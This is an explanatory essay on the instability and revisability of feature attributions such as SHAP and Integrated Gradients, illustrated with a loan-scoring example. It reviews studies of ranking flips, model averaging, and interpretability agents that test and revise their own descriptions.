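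The lender would have this problem if it recorded income as a* = a − 1, so that full income became 0. Its formula would become

f = 10(a* + 1) + 20(a* + 1)b

The applicant still scores 30, but input times gradient now gives her income 0 × 30 = 0. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives income 0 and history 20, because that baseline now means full income and no history. Moving the baseline to (−1, 0) restores the attributions of 20 for income and 10 for history.

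Kindermans and colleagues solved the problem for their first shift by using the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline. This baseline failed when they added a checkerboard to every image, because a uniform image no longer represented a blank one. A baseline has to keep its meaning when the encoding changes, so defining it as "no income" is safer than defining it as "zero".

### Why no ranking suits every retrained model

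When income and history are closely correlated, retraining can replace 10a + 20ab with the almost equally good 10b + 20ab, which reverses their ranking. Caraker and colleagues build their 2026 theorem, the "Attribution Impossibility", on such pairs of models. It concerns rankings of features for a model as a whole, and three properties one might want from them:

- A faithful ranking puts income above history whenever the model's attributions do.
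- A stable ranking is the same for every model.
- A full ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose one good model gives income a higher attribution than history, and another does the reverse. A full ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put history first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts history first instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

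The main assumption is that both models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do when two correlated features are equally useful, because swapping the features' roles in one model gives another that fits the population just as well but reverses the attributions. They also argue that any training procedure that involves chance and treats the features alike will sometimes produce each order of attributions, though they acknowledge that one step in this argument is informal.

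They checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, which also shows how much each result assumes:

| Result | Axioms beyond the two opposed models |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and full | None |
| The theorem applies to gradient-boosted trees | Four, about which feature the trees use first and how often they use each |
| The favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation | Nine, including that attributions are proportional to how often the trees use a feature |
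| Averaging over models converges as they describe | All 16 |

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the remaining errors. When two features are correlated, the one the first tree uses takes most of the signal they share, leaving less for the other. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula in the table predicts that trees will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They accept that such formulas give only the order of magnitude, and the main theorem doesn't depend on them.

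They mistakenly write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any two correlated features swapped places in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, so the most important feature didn't necessarily change in 68% of the datasets, as they write in their introduction.

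The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, which have more pairs to check. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate, since 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But by their own figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, which would be a false alarm. If a dataset had 30 such independent pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%.

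The importance ranking of two features can flip at most half the time, which happens when neither is more important on average. In a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their ranking flipped 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance flipped only 2% of the time. In loan data from Lending Club, an American lender, the applicant's age and length of credit history never flipped despite a correlation of 0.86, because age contributed about three times as much.

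Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal would depend on which model the lender used.

Other studies have found stability ranging from near-perfect to very low. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) ranked features using data on elite football and found an average correlation across seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for a neural network. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the top five features across 190 pairs of seeds, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Two kinds of tree model scored 0.80 and 0.76. A neural network scored 0.38, so its lists typically shared fewer than three features. But over all 47 features,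 a linear model was more stable than the tree models, whose many unimportant features changed places at random.

Retraining with different seeds can also fail to reveal instability. The boosting software that Caraker and colleagues used produces identical models for every seed if it trains on all the rows and columns each time. When they instead trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features in the breast cancer data were unstable.

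### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, averages each feature's attribution over many separately trained models. It reports features as tied when their averages don't distinguish them, rather than ranking every feature.

The number of models needed depends on the gap Δ between two features' average attributions, and on the noise σ, which is the standard deviation of the difference between their attributions from one model to the next. Averaging M models divides the variance σ² by M, so the chance of getting the order wrong is about

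Φ(−Δ√M / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires Δ√M / σ to be at least 1.645, and squaring gives

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

With noise of 1 and a gap of 0.5, this is 2.71 × 1 / 0.25 = 10.84, so the lender needs 11 models. A single model would get the order wrong about 31% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, the lender would need 271 models. If the features are equally important, no number of models is enough.

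Even then, two averages will almost never match exactly, so reporting a tie requires a threshold. Caraker and colleagues divide the difference between the averages by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. The result can also fall below 1.96 because the lender trained too few models.

They state that averaging 25 or more models brings the flip rate below 1%, but this figure comes from one test on synthetic data. In another test, averaging 25 models reduced the rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. For worst perimeter and worst area, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It was 0% with 50 models, but they had trained only 50 on those data, so they had no second set to compare.

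Averaging helps most where rankings are already unstable. In the companion paper *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), averaging raised stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices.

For small decision trees, a program can list the near-best models directly, without relying on random retraining to find them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with rankings from at least 10,000 good ones. On a banking dataset the correlation was −0.22, so the best tree's ranking was a poor indicator of the others. The correlation rose to 0.64 when the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best.

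### Are the scores right for each model?

A defender of attribution methods can argue that the scores are right for each model and only the models differ. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, and they tested how much of the instability comes from the method. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, with 50 new background cases each time. In these runs, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, and this fell to 4% with 200 background cases, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. Worst perimeter and worst area never changed order in the fixed network, but they flipped 40% of the time across the retrained ones.

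The reply is mostly right about retraining. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether two models will have similar attributions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks with similar predictions can have different explanations. The source of randomness also mattered. Shuffling the training data or switching off random units during training generally left explanations fairly consistent.

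Models can disagree even when their features are independent. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores with the formula

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Delinquencies are missed payments, from 0 to 24, and utilization is the share of available credit in use, from 0 to 1. With values spread evenly over these ranges, the average size of a feature's SHAP score is its weight times a quarter of its range. That gives 4 × 24/4 = 24 for delinquencies and 100 × 1/4 = 25 for utilization. Li then trained five models, which he describes as equally accurate:

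| Model | Delinquencies | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| True formula | 24 | 25 |
| Random forest | 22.4 | 24 |
| Support vector machine | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Convolutional network | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 22.1 | 23.7 |

The support vector machine and the convolutional network reverse the true order. Because a model that had learned the formula exactly would score 24 and 25, the reversals must come from errors in the models or in the estimated SHAP values. The support vector machine's gap of 0.2 is small enough that either kind of error could explain it. For the convolutional network, the defender would probably say that the SHAP values are correct for a slightly wrong model. That is a good answer for someone studying the network, but not for someone who wants to know what determines credit scores.

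Li's figures also show that a pilot of five models can mislead about how many models to average. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the gap and the noise from a pilot of that size. If we treat Li's five models as the pilot, the average gap is 0.12 and the variance is about 3.3, so the formula gives roughly 600 models. With the true gap of 1, it gives 9. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes repeated runs of one training procedure.

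### Explaining the deployed model or the data

An applicant refused a loan needs an explanation of the model the lender used. Suppose that model is 10a + 20ab, where a is income and b is history, and that retraining produces the same model half the time and 10b + 20ab the other half. When a and b are both 1, averaging attributions over the retrained models gives income and history 15 points each, while the correct scores for the deployed model are 20 and 10. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaged attributions for the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. This seems wrong when one model made the decision, because the notice must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored.

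The lender could also average the models' predictions and use the resulting model, 5a + 5b + 20ab, to make decisions. Its Shapley values at (1, 1) are 15 for a and 15 for b, so the averaged attribution would describe the model in use.

The same distinction applies to audits. Caraker and colleagues argue that checking a single lending model for reliance on a stand-in for race, such as postcode, is a coin flip if postcode is correlated with an equally important feature. That is true of an audit meant to judge the lender's training procedure. But if the deployed model relies on postcode, this affects applicants whether or not a retrained model would also rely on it.

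The average is more useful to a researcher studying why borrowers default, because reporting income and history as tied is better than publishing an order that another seed would reverse. But a stable score can still mislead. In the example of estimating pay from deposits and transfers, every good model subtracts the transfers, so transfers would keep their large score after any amount of averaging, even though they are unrelated to pay.

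Some users need both kinds of explanation. A lender that retrains its model every month might refuse an applicant for low income in March and for a short credit history in April, even though nothing about her has changed. The lender could give her the scores from the model that made each decision and add that retraining often changes which of the two factors ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues suggest a similar warning for developers debugging a deployed model.

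## The argument for treating attribution as revisable

A lender can warn a refused applicant that retraining often reverses the order of her reasons, but the warning gives her no way to find out whether the reasons were right. Researchers in several fields think an explanation should stay open to correction after someone has delivered it. Put together, their case has four premises:

1. An attribution rests on choices and estimates that could be wrong.
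2. Some of these errors show only when someone tests the account on new cases.
3. Current practice has no step at which such a test changes the account.
4. A procedure with that step corrects errors.

If all four hold, people should treat an attribution as a provisional account of the model.

### Can an exact score be wrong?

One objection to the first premise is that exact Shapley values are calculated by arithmetic, so no later discovery could change them. With an empty application as the baseline, for example, the lender's formula 10a + 20ab gives the applicant 20 points for income (a) and 10 for history (b).

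This is true of the numbers, but the lender uses them to answer someone's question. If the applicant asked why she was approved and the lender divided up her points, it explained the wrong score, however carefully it did the calculation.

Other choices are harder to call wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise many explanation methods for having free parameters with no stated meaning, such as LIME's definition of a neighbourhood. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 26.5% said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Different neighbourhood weights gave the credit applicant different LIME scores, but neither set of scores is a mistake until someone says what the weights are for. The first premise therefore holds only for choices that have a purpose against which they can be judged.

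### Errors that ordinary cases hide

A local attribution describes a single prediction, but under the sufficiency requirement in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), other cases can count against it. If "contains a zebra" justifies labelling one photograph "savannah", then every photograph with a zebra should get the same label, even if the explanation for it mentions something else. The paper measures sufficiency by how uniform the predictions are among inputs that share the property.

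A lender could refuse to make any such promise, but then the applicant wouldn't learn how a longer credit history would affect her application, which is often what she wanted the explanation to tell her.

When an explanation implies predictions, ordinary cases may not expose the false ones. Suppose the lender's staff read the scores of 20 and 10 as a formula, 20a + 10b, and 98% of applicants have either both full income and full history or neither. The formula is exactly right for all of them. It is 10 points too high for the other 2%, who have only one, so the average error across all applicants is only 0.2 points.

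Li proves a general result about this. Suppose an explanation's average error exceeds that of the truth by at most ε, but by at least δ in some region. If a share λ of cases moves into that region, the average excess error is at least

λδ − ε

If 20% of the lender's cases move into the group with only one feature, the lower bound is 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 = 1.8 points. The actual figure is 2.16 points, more than ten times the original error. Li compares explanations with the truth about the data, but the same calculation works for comparing them with a lender's model.

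Not every error needs new cases. For example, a credible interval can reveal sampling error in the scores of a single applicant.

### How often anyone corrects an explanation

Moshkovitz and colleagues supply most of the evidence for the third premise in their position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Besides the survey, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from ICML and two similar conferences:

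| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Study interactive explanations instead of "static one-shot" ones | 18% |
| Define explainability or interpretability formally | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so small differences between these figures mean little. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, so the table describes explainability research in general.

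The survey is more relevant, since most respondents had used feature attribution. Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of these assumed they were correct because they matched their expectations, and three were unsure. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. These findings fit the paper's criticism that explanations are often "generated and discarded".

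But the same survey can also be used to argue against the premise, because many respondents did check their explanations: 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% ran sanity checks and 35.3% used a quantitative metric. About three-quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mostly tests its plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a bad model should surprise an expert. On the reported benefits, Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's authors, writes in the retrospective *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that researchers get value from these tools by ad hoc means, if at all, and cannot quantify it. Most respondents worked in academia, so the survey is also weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Neither survey included a question about whether anyone had changed an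 explanation after it failed a test. The evidence supports the weaker premise that a correction step is uncommon.

Li goes further and calls existing methods "single-loop systems", a term from the organizational theorists Argyris and Schön. Single-loop learning corrects mistakes within a fixed framework, while double-loop learning takes persistent mistakes as a sign that the framework itself is wrong. A lender that samples more orders to estimate its Shapley values is doing single-loop learning. It would be doing double-loop learning if it found that separate scores for income and history kept mispredicting applicants, and added a score for having both.

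SHAP doesn't revise its own attributions. A developer can choose a new baseline after a bad prediction, but has to run a test and notice the failure first. An applicant who receives a printed list of reasons usually can't do either. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, who work on explanation through dialogue, describe the state of the art as "one-shot, non-personalized, and one-way".

### What an explanation commits its giver to

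Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, give a formal account of how a new case can count against an old explanation. A user submits an input, receives an output and an explanation, and may then submit another input. In their account, each explanation commits the system to some behaviour on other inputs, at least until something defeats that commitment. They leave the exact commitment to be defined for each application, because it depends on how people interpret the explanation.

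Take the lender again, which approves anyone with 25 points or more, and whose staff read the scores as 20a + 10b:

| Step | Income, history | What the account predicts | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain a decision | 1, 1 | Nothing yet; the lender adopts 20a + 10b | 30 points, approved |
| 2. Test the account | 1, 0.5 | 25 points, approved | 20 points, refused |
| 3. Test the revised account | 1, 0.7 | 24 points, refused | 24 points, refused |

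Between steps 2 and 3, the lender revises its account. It has seen two applicants with full income, one who scored 30 with a full history and one who scored 20 with half a history. The straight line through these results is 10 + 20b, so the lender adopts this formula for people with full income. The old formula would have given the third applicant 27 points and a loan.

In Paulino-Passos and Toni's notation, ⊨ means "commits to". Let E₁ be the old account, E₂ the new one, and x the third applicant:

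E₁ ⊨ (x, approved)

E₁, E₂ ⊨ (x, refused)

Adding E₂ has removed a conclusion that followed from E₁ alone. In classical logic, extra premises never remove a conclusion. Paulino Passos explains in *Non-monotonicity in case-based reasoning and explanations with applications to legal reasoning* that reasoning is called non-monotonic when it may retract conclusions given new information.

Without a rule for resolving conflicts, the lender would now be committed to both approving and refusing x. Paulino-Passos and Toni suggest letting the more specific explanation prevail, which here is E₂, since it covers only people with full income. E₁ still applies to everyone else. For someone with half an income and a full history, E₁ predicts 20 points, but the model gives 15. The lender refuses this person at either score, so the case is a counterexample to E₁ as an account of scores but not of decisions.

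Apart from variation due to random sampling, methods like SHAP explain each input separately, so later queries never change an earlier applicant's scores. Paulino-Passos and Toni call this property interaction-stability. The applicant's scores of 20 and 10 stay on record, and only what people may infer from them changes. An explainer without this property could later replace the scores themselves.

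Paulino-Passos and Toni also discuss cautious monotonicity, which requires that when one of an account's predictions comes true, its other predictions still stand. When the model refuses the third applicant as expected, the lender should still expect it to approve someone at (1, 1). They suspect that violations would bother users, but they leave experiments with people to future work.

Their rules determine which explanation prevails, which may not be the true one. They point out that a malicious explainer could use its record of past answers to avoid contradicting itself. A lender, for example, could invent a narrow exception for every awkward case.

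A method can also avoid retractions by limiting which cases its explanations cover. Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning*, study a classifier that decides new cases by comparing them with past ones. Its explanations are trees of past cases for and against a decision. They prove that whenever a tree can be adapted to a new case, it gives the classifier's decision, so no later case can defeat it. In their credit example, the tree for a 90-year-old earning £200,000 also gives the decision for a 50-year-old earning £50,000, but it doesn't apply to a 19-year-old earning £110,000. Attributions for neural networks have no comparable guarantee, so anyone who uses them to predict other cases has to expect some retractions.

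### Kinds of revision

People can mean quite different things by revising an attribution:

| Kind of change | Example | Source of any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | The applicant asks about the decision, not the points, and 20 and 10 become ½ and ½ | A clearer question |
| Re-estimating | One sampled order gave 30 and 0, and averaging both orders gives 20 and 10 | Less sampling error |
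| Testing by intervention | The lender runs the model with half a history and replaces 20a + 10b for people with full income | New outputs from the model |
| Answering an objection | A loan officer points to a refused applicant whom the account says the model would approve | Somebody else's evidence or argument |
| Explaining a changed model | The lender retrains, gets 10b + 20ab, and reports 10 and 20 | None, as far as the old model is concerned |

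Restating the question doesn't imply that the first answer was false. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) describes the process as a game between a bank and a would-be borrower, in which she asks questions and the bank has to work out what puzzles her. The attribution contract that Nguyen proposes would let them record the question they settle on.

Testing by intervention is an old idea. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a hypothetical user who gets a LIME explanation for an image, edits out the background, resubmits the image and checks the new explanation. The agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) are instructed to address why earlier hypotheses failed before proposing another.

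Rago, Li and Toni, in *Interactive explanations by conflict resolution via argumentative exchanges*, treat explanation as a way for people and AI models to resolve conflicts by exchanging arguments. Some objections reveal more about the model than others. The loan officer who points to a refused applicant supplies a test result. An officer who objects that history should count for more may be right about lending, but that objection is not evidence of how the lender's model works.

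The last row of the table is not a revision, because the model has changed. Changing the model to fit the explanation is not a revision either. Suppose the lender has told everyone that it scores people by 20a + 10b, and then adopts that formula to avoid embarrassment. The explanation is now correct, and people with full income and half a history will start getting loans. This may be a good policy, but the lender still hasn't learned why it refused them before.

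Moshkovitz and colleagues want systems that use feedback to update either the explanation or the model, and they ask designers to specify what changes and who may change it. Specifying this seems essential if both kinds of update share an interface. Otherwise, a complaint about a wrong explanation could change the model, and with it people's decisions.

Li's remedy changes both the explanations and the predictor. One language-model agent writes explanations, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the prompts when the predictions fail. In a simpler test, on simulated credit scores, Li gave GPT-4o explanations of varying quality. Its typical error was 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true formula. This is good evidence that an accurate explanation of the data can help a predictor, but it doesn't test whether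 revising an explanation of a model corrects it when the model stays the same.

### What makes a revised attribution better

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a changed attribution need not be a better one. To call the old scores mistaken, the lender needs a standard of error that the scores themselves don't provide. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that, in debugging, an interpretation must be falsifiable to be reliably correctable, and that falsifiability requires predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success.

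The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* can supply a standard, since it asks attributions to predict the effects of a chosen set of changes within a chosen tolerance. Say the lender picks a tolerance of 5 points and three changes to the application at (1, 1). Removing income costs 30 points, removing history costs 20, and removing both costs 30:

| Account | Predicted loss: income | Predicted loss: history | Predicted loss: both | Largest error |
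|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Occlusion | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Best possible pair of scores | 23.3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 for income, 20 for having both | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

No pair of scores passes, so computing them more carefully or switching to another attribution method would not help. The lender has to change the form of the explanation by reporting the joint points separately. This corrects the explanation, but the result is no longer a feature attribution in the usual sense of one score per feature.

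The verdict also depends on the standard. The Shapley values pass if the tolerance is 10 points, and occlusion is perfect if the lender cares only about removing one feature at a time. The critic is right that nobody can start revising until someone has made these choices. Nguyen's rule helps because it takes the features to change and the score to measure from the stated question, but it doesn't set a tolerance.

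Another part of the objection is that recomputing the same kind of score adds no information. Integrated Gradients assigned the same score to the number of credit accounts in two models that respond in opposite ways to an extra account, and every exact recalculation would do the same. However long a language model reflected on this score, it could not tell which of the two models it was explaining without running the lender's model.

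Even though an attribution has to be checked by running the model, it is worth keeping alongside the test results because it can predict the next case. A list of results doesn't do that by itself, whereas 10 + 20b predicted 24 points for the third applicant before the lender ran the model. Many curves pass through the lender's first two results, and anyone can keep adjusting an account until it fits every past test, so only a prediction made in advance can show that the account is wrong.

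Correlated features raise a different problem, because sometimes they have no true order to discover. If income and history are equally important on average and retraining reverses their order half the time, a procedure that keeps revising until one ranks higher will report a ranking produced by chance in training. Caraker and colleagues argue that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't solve this when the features have equal causal effects. They also prove that every method for such features either gives rankings that can flip after retraining or reports ties, so revision can only replace one of these drawbacks with the other.

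Changing "income matters most" to "income and history are tied" can correct a general account of models trained on these data, but it could add an error to an account of the one model that refused an applicant.

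## Experiments on testing and revising explanations against the model

In the credit example, the lender tested its explanation of the model, found a mistake and corrected it. Revision may work less well in practice, because an explainer can misread a test or replace one error with another. To show that revision helps, an experiment should keep the model fixed, use a case where the right answer is known in advance, and include a second explainer that has similar resources but cannot revise. A study of image models comes closest to meeting these conditions.

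### How SAIA tests its descriptions

SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its descriptions are about an image model's input, although they don't score the parts of a particular image. It works in rounds:

1. SAIA looks at the real photographs that the model scores highest and lists attributes that might explain the scores.
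2. It writes code to test these ideas. The code generates new images or edits existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and records the model's scores.
3. It settles on a description, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
4. A separate copy of the language model reads the description and writes prompts for 20 pictures of teddy bears. Ten have the attribute and should score high, and ten lack it and should score low.
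5. An image generator makes the pictures and the model scores them.
6. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, SAIA studies the pictures that broke the prediction and begins another round.

In the teddy bear example, pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, whether or not the setting was educational. SAIA therefore changed its hypothesis from "educational settings" to "child interaction", while the image model stayed the same.

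SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If no description passes within ten rounds, it returns the one whose predictions fitted best. Ten rounds cost about $3.

### What SAIA found in models with planted attributes

SAIA's developers built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as on colour, background or the age of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a program that checks for the planted attribute. For instance, one bird detector gives a bird on a beach its full score and lowers the score of a bird anywhere else.

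The developers compared SAIA with three systems that don't revise their conclusions. The first describes the highest-scoring images without experiments. The second does experiments but never tests its final description. The third runs ten copies of the second and keeps whichever description predicts best.

To test a description, the developers generated 20 images and counted how often the description correctly predicted whether an image would score high or low. The average accuracy of SAIA's descriptions rose over the rounds and approached that of the true description. SAIA clearly outperformed all three alternatives, whether the planted reliance was strong or weak.

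This measure is almost the same as the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so luck could produce part of the rise. If ten descriptions each predict 80% of images correctly in the long run, the best of them will score about 93% on average on a test of 20 images. But the system that keeps the best of ten descriptions benefits from luck in the same way, and SAIA still beat it.

A more independent test compared the descriptions with the planted answers. GPT-4 read the true description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from a rival, and chose the closer match. With strong reliance, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, a modest lead over the 50% expected from an even match.

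Revision seems to help most when a model needs two attributes at once. The developers made five such models, including a bench detector that gives its full score only to wooden benches on beaches. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five, while the agent that never tested its conclusion found both in none. Pictures with only one attribute score low, so testing them quickly reveals that a description is incomplete.

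SAIA did much worse on five models that accept either of two attributes. It found both attributes in only one model, and the other agent again found both in none. The test is weak here because it can pass a description that omits one attribute. Suppose SAIA concludes that a detector prefers wooden benches, but the detector also accepts any bench on a beach. SAIA then tests ten wooden benches and ten metal ones. If no metal bench is on a beach, all 20 predictions come true and the description passes.

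SAIA's developers suggest that it stops once it has found one attribute. This could explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither attribute. For the bench detector, its answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which probably overlaps with wooden benches without being the same thing.

### Could the agent have guessed?

Researchers often evaluate interpretability agents by testing whether they can replicate known findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* warns that an agent may do well by remembering a published analysis or by using superficial cues. The human explanation that the agent must match may also be subjective or incomplete.

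SAIA can't have remembered the planted attributes, because its developers built the models for this study. But it might have guessed some, because many follow stereotypes, such as an apron detector that scores higher when the wearer is a woman. SAIA's instructions also name demographic and contextual biases and give surfboards on a beach as an example.

To test for this, the developers reversed the stereotypes, so that the apron detector gave higher scores to aprons worn by men. SAIA's descriptions of these models were less accurate, but they still improved over the rounds. The developers attribute the lower accuracy to the language model's existing biases. The image generator has some of the same biases, since it almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

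The developers also deliberately biased the image generator while SAIA studied a tie detector that scored men higher. SAIA found the right answer at every level of bias, but took more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, which makes sense because SAIA needs pictures of women in ties to discover that the detector scores them lower. In another test, the developers replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with blanks, and SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials.

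### Attributes in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also studied two widely used models, in which nobody had planted anything. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and YOLOv8 detects objects and was tested here for use in self-driving cars. The developers then checked SAIA's descriptions on real photographs as well as generated images:

| Model and object | Attribute SAIA reported | Generated images: score with and without it | Real photographs: score with and without it |
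|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

All the differences go in the direction SAIA predicted, though CLIP's difference for wine glasses on real photographs was only 0.01. The pedestrian result is striking and could matter for safety, but photographs with crosswalks may differ from other street scenes in many ways. For example, people on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera. Adding a crosswalk to a photograph and changing nothing else would be a stronger test, and SAIA already has an editing tool that could attempt it.

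### InterpAgent and the problem of five candidates

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies a similar loop to internal features of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. Most of these features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

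The usual way to label a feature is to show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a description. The InterpAgent system starts with such a description. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through Gemma and records the results. It then scores the description on seven metrics, finds the weakest and revises the description.

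The original description of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Texts written to fit this description activated the feature no more than the controls did. InterpAgent found that the feature responded to informal French. Texts that matched InterpAgent's best revised description activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than the controls did.

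Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each feature's original description against up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They present this as a consistent improvement over one-shot descriptions.

These figures are much less impressive than they look. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, one of the four revised versions would come first 80% of the time. The original would win the other 20%. The full results show how often each version won, in percent:

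| Language model and layer of Gemma | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
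| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |

With Gemini, the original won almost exactly as often as expected by chance. With Claude, it won for 10 features, compared with 12 expected by chance, a difference too small to mean much. With GPT-4o mini, it won far more often than the 20% expected by chance.

The revised descriptions of a feature often resemble one another, but 20% is still a better comparison than 50%. An equally good original would win half the time if the revisions were effectively one description with one score, and by that standard even GPT-4o mini's revisions would look like an improvement. However, similar descriptions can get very different scores. Two revisions for the French feature both mention informal French and discussions of technology and troubleshooting, yet the gap between matching texts and controls was 2.2 standard deviations for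 one and −0.7 for the other. With scores this noisy, the revisions have a large advantage because there are four of them.

A simple control would be to have the same language model write four more descriptions without seeing any test results, then compare them with the original in the same way. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report such a control, so their win rates are weak evidence that revision helps.

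Revision made some descriptions worse. For a feature that responded to several kinds of technical text, the original description mentioned medical research. The four later versions added pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, and all ranked below the original. InterpAgent flagged this feature as probably having more than one meaning, which may be more useful than another attempt at a single label.

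The loop costs about 34 times as much as a one-shot description, but still less than a cent per feature with GPT-4o mini. The cost therefore matters less than whether the extra steps improve the result.

### RashomonLLM revises the predictor too

Li's RashomonLLM uses three agents to write, apply and revise explanations, and tests its rules against real outcomes. One application predicts whether users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou will click on a live stream. The initial rules gave weight to the price of a user's device and were 66.8% accurate on 1,000 held-out records. Using its errors to revise the rules, the system dropped the price requirement and relied on how often the user had clicked before. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, then to 77.1% after two more revisions.

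Li also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On data about bank customers who might leave and patients recovering from transplants, the results were:

| Version | Bank customers: accuracy | Transplant patients: root-mean-square error in months |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.1% | 19.8 |
| Prediction without any explanation | 90.3% | 21.3 |
| Explanation without reflection on errors | 83.8% | 26.4 |
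| All three agents, but only one pass | 73.6% | 38.4 |

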